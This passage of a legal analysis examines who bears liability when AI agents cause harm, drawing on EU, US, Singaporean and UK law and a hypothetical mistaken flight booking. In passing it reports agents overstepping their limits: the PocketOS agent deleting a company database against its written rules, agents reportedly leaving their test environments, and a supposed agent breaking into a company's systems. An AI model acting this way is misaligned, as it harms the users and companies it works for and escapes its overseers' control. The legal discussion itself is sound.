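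The Act also exempts private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes from deployers' duties. Someone whose agent sells their old keyboard therefore has no duty under Article 26 to keep logs. An employer who uses the same product to rank job applicants may have that duty.

DLA Piper (2026) reports that companies regularly ask whether tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk because people could use them for almost anything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. This should worry providers of general-purpose agents. Excluding a use in the terms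 of service won't help if the advertising promotes it.

Under a literal reading of that paragraph, an agent advertised for "any task" could count as high-risk even when a customer uses it only to book restaurants. But the guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version won't bind the courts. Providers will probably respond by writing clearer exclusions.

Those exclusions can shift duties to the deployer. Under Article 25, a business takes on a provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a general system so that the system becomes high-risk. An office manager could do this without realising it by setting a general email agent to sort job applications.

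Some rules already apply to agents outside the high-risk category. Since 2 August 2026, providers of systems that interact directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that bargains with strangers on a marketplace seems to fall under this rule. The amended Act also lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order companies under its direct supervision to explain their systems and retain relevant data. Panai, Feliciano and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that providers must also comply with other laws, including the GDPR.

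### Suing over a product nobody can see inside

The AI Act regulates companies but doesn't give an injured person a general right to compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets injured people claim compensation for some kinds of harm. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

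The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. A claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect caused by a later update under its control, which matters for agents whose behaviour changes after purchase.

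A claimant who can't see how an agent works may still have enough evidence to make their claim plausible. If they present it, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product is defective.

Disclosure may still leave the claimant with millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes whichever of these the claimant couldn't prove, and the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. Under the directive's recitals, the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to qualify for this presumption.

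This is a good answer to opacity, but it covers only certain losses. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data that they don't use professionally. If an agent deletes a family's only copies of its photographs, the family may be able to claim the cost of recovering them. PocketOS couldn't claim for its deleted database, because it is a company and the data was for business. Financial loss alone doesn't qualify, and neither does a breach of privacy, so the directive wouldn't have helped Matt Robb over his home address.

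The directive is mainly about manufacturers. A deployer can count as one if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, but a business that simply uses an agent usually won't. Claims against that business depend on contracts and national negligence rules. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

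### California bars one excuse

In the United States, a claimant usually has to rely on laws that predate agents. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) describes suits under existing law as one of the main near-term routes to redress, because federal AI legislation is moving slowly. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, and that experts warn existing law may not cover agents that go rogue.

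California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused a harm from arguing in court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The law's definition of AI, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, which easily includes an agent that sends emails.

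The law firm Baker Botts accurately calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable. A claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. Under the ordinary negligence rule cited in the California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis, for example, that means showing that the defendant caused the injury through a lack of ordinary care. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, or show that someone else was at fault.

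If a car rental firm sued PocketOS in California over lost bookings, PocketOS couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. It could argue that it had no reason to know the token could delete a volume, and that Railway should have delayed the deletion. The case would then be about what each company knew and controlled.

"Used" is broad too. The law covers private users as well as businesses, so someone whose agent damages another person's files can't cite the agent's autonomy as a defense either.

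California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are also state AI laws, but they regulate companies that develop the most powerful models. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. None of the three covers a dentist just for letting an agent book appointments. They may produce safety information that helps the dentist choose an agent, but they don't specify which of the agent's actions the dentist should approve or log.

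### The FTC's position

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. On 25 September 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told a Reuters event in Austin that he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that people don't treat a tool as the problem when it carries out a person's instructions. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Ferguson also said companies had claimed to have lost control of a system when audit trails showed that it had followed its instructions.

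That last claim is too broad, since the PocketOS agent broke its written rules, according to the company's founder. But Ferguson's conclusion doesn't depend on that claim. Brinsa points out that the agent never exceeded the access it had been given. People chose its tools and credentials, and they can answer for those choices even when the agent disobeys.

In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan writes that Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates "a de facto federal standard" and that companies will need unalterable logs of who authorised a task, with what permissions and limits. Such logs would be very useful to a company under investigation, but no FTC rule requires them for agents in general. Ferguson's remarks describe how he intends to enforce existing law, and he opposes new legislation for now.

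His record also suggests limits to that enforcement. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews. He argued that a provider isn't liable merely because customers could misuse a product with lawful uses. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. But in the same dissent he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. A company that falsely promises its agent always asks before spending money would be a more natural target than one whose agent made a mistake.

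By the end of September the FTC had reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over their controls on agents and over incidents in which agents left their test environments. Such an investigation can produce evidence that a customer would never get, but it doesn't directly compensate the customer, and private individuals can't sue under the FTC Act.

Zweifel-Keegan reports testimony by Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US hacking law, isn't well suited to agents because it requires proof that a person intentionally accessed a computer. If an agent breaks into a company's system while doing a harmless task, its deployer may not have intended the break-in. Negligence law is easier to apply in such a case because it concerns the care that the deployer took.

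### When an agent's click binds its user

Lawmakers dealt with automated contracts decades before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can act without a person reviewing each action. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what they did or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

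A lot depends on that condition. Mondaq's *Contracting by agent* separates three issues that a dispute can raise: whose agent it was, whether it had authority, and whether the transaction amounted to assent to particular terms. For example, a user may authorise an agent to buy a replacement water filter and later dispute the automatic subscription that came with it. The seller can probably show that the agent placed the order, but may find it much harder to show that the user agreed to a monthly payment.

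A user who connects a payment card and asks an agent to buy something must usually honour an ordinary purchase that fits the request. The official comments on the 1999 law treat electronic agents as tools whose users are generally responsible for the results. They also mention the possibility of autonomous programs and leave courts room to adapt. If a stranger hijacks the agent and orders ten televisions, the user has a far stronger argument that the order wasn't theirs.

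The law also has a rule for mistakes, but it fits agents badly. An individual who makes an error when dealing with a seller's automated system can sometimes cancel if the system gave no chance to correct it and the person reports it promptly. The rule covers errors "made by the individual", and it isn't clear that this includes errors made by the individual's own software. Most shops also show a review page before payment, which gives a chance to correct errors.

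Singapore's highest court faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The platform reversed the trades and argued that they were a mistake. The majority held the platform to the trades. They looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program, because the program could only follow its instructions. This approach is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model, since nobody wrote a rule that led to a given purchase.

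The UN's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting includes an optional rule that a party can't rely on an automated action if it knew, or should have known, that the other side couldn't reasonably have expected that action. A hotel that receives an order for 400 rooms from a family's agent might have to check with the family before charging the card. The rule has legal force only in places that adopt it.

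An agent's click can also signal consent to the use of personal data. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) describes a shift from "I choose" to "the AI agent chooses for me". Under the GDPR, consent to the use of personal data must be specific and informed. If an agent clicks "accept all" on a cookie banner while buying shoes, that click may not be valid consent to tracking, even if the purchase contract is valid.

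### An early chatbot case and later rulings

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known case about a company's responsibility for what its AI told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel.

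Air Canada refused the refund. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It found that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

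The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot only gave information, and the evidence was unusually simple because Moffatt had a screenshot. His case supports the general point that a business can't disclaim responsibility for its software, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when a customer's own agent makes the mistake.

In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant, Derek Mobley, proceed with a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applicants. The judge accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent in the legal sense because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to it. The ruling came early in the case and did not decide whether Workday was liable, but it suggests that a software company can share an employer's liability when its product takes over the employer's decisions. In Amazon's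 case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit treated Comet as the user's tool, but only to decide who had accessed Amazon's computers.

### Guidance written for agents

Some governments have published advice specifically on agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework, which is voluntary, advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions, and check over time whether that oversight still works. It also emphasises that organisations remain accountable for their agents.

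In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority advised businesses that they are responsible under consumer law for what their AI agents do, much as they are for their employees, even if another company supplied the agent. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, published a report on agents in January. It sets out early thinking rather than formal guidance, but it says organisations stay responsible for how their agents use personal data.

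This advice is more practical for deployers than most of the legislation. A small business could follow Singapore's recommendation on irreversible actions right away, for instance by letting its agent draft refunds but not pay them. In a lawsuit, a claimant may also cite such guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

### The wrong Portland

Suppose a woman in San Francisco tells her shopping agent, "Book me a flight to Portland for my sister's wedding, under $400." The wedding is in Portland, Maine, and the address is in her calendar. The agent buys a non-refundable $240 ticket to Portland, Oregon. She notices two weeks later, after any free cancellation period has ended.

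The airline has a strong case for keeping the money. She authorised a flight to "Portland" within her budget, the agent bought one, and the airline had no indication that she meant a different city. She has a better argument against the agent's provider, but she would need a legal basis, such as a broken promise in the provider's terms or advertising. Those terms may also limit what she can recover. In California, the provider couldn't use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but it could still argue that her request was ambiguous.

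The outcome would depend heavily on a few records.

| Record | Who holds it | Whom it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Her request and any later messages | The user and the provider | The provider, if she wrote only "Portland"; the user, if she later added "Maine" |
| The calendar entry, and the tool call showing whether the agent opened it | The user has the entry; the provider has the tool call | The user, if the agent read the address and ignored it |
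| The approval prompt as it appeared on her screen | The provider | The provider and the airline, if it read "Portland, Oregon, non-refundable"; the user, if it read only "Flight, $240" |
| The booking pages and fare conditions sent to the agent | The airline, and perhaps the provider in screenshots | The airline, if the pages named the state and offered a chance to correct the booking; the user, if they were misleading |
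| The account, signature or other sign that an agent was buying | The airline | The airline, to connect the order to her; possibly the user, if the airline knew that its page confused agents |
| The card payment and any spending limit | The card company and the payment service | The airline, if the payment was within the limit; the user, if it exceeded one |
| The instructions and summaries in the agent's context | The provider | The user, if the harness had dropped "Maine" from her request |

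The provider holds most of the evidence she would need against it. She can save the chat and her calendar entry, but she may never have seen the agent's tool calls. In Europe, the GDPR would let her request her personal data, and California's privacy law gives her a similar right against larger companies. But the response might include her messages and omit the provider's hidden instructions. A lawsuit could force more disclosure, but few people would pay a lawyer to recover $240.

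The AI Act's logging duties wouldn't help her, even after they take effect, unless the agent counted as high-risk. The revised Product Liability Directive wouldn't help either, because her loss is purely financial. If she told her card company that the payment was fraudulent, the airline could point out that she had given the agent her card for this kind of purchase.

Slightly different facts would change who should pay. If the airline's page had labelled the Oregon flight as one to Maine, her claim would be against the airline, and the page would matter more than anything the agent had written. If she had approved a prompt that clearly showed "Portland, Oregon", she would probably bear the loss herself. If the provider had promised to refund mistaken purchases, she could claim under that promise and might need only the booking and her original message.
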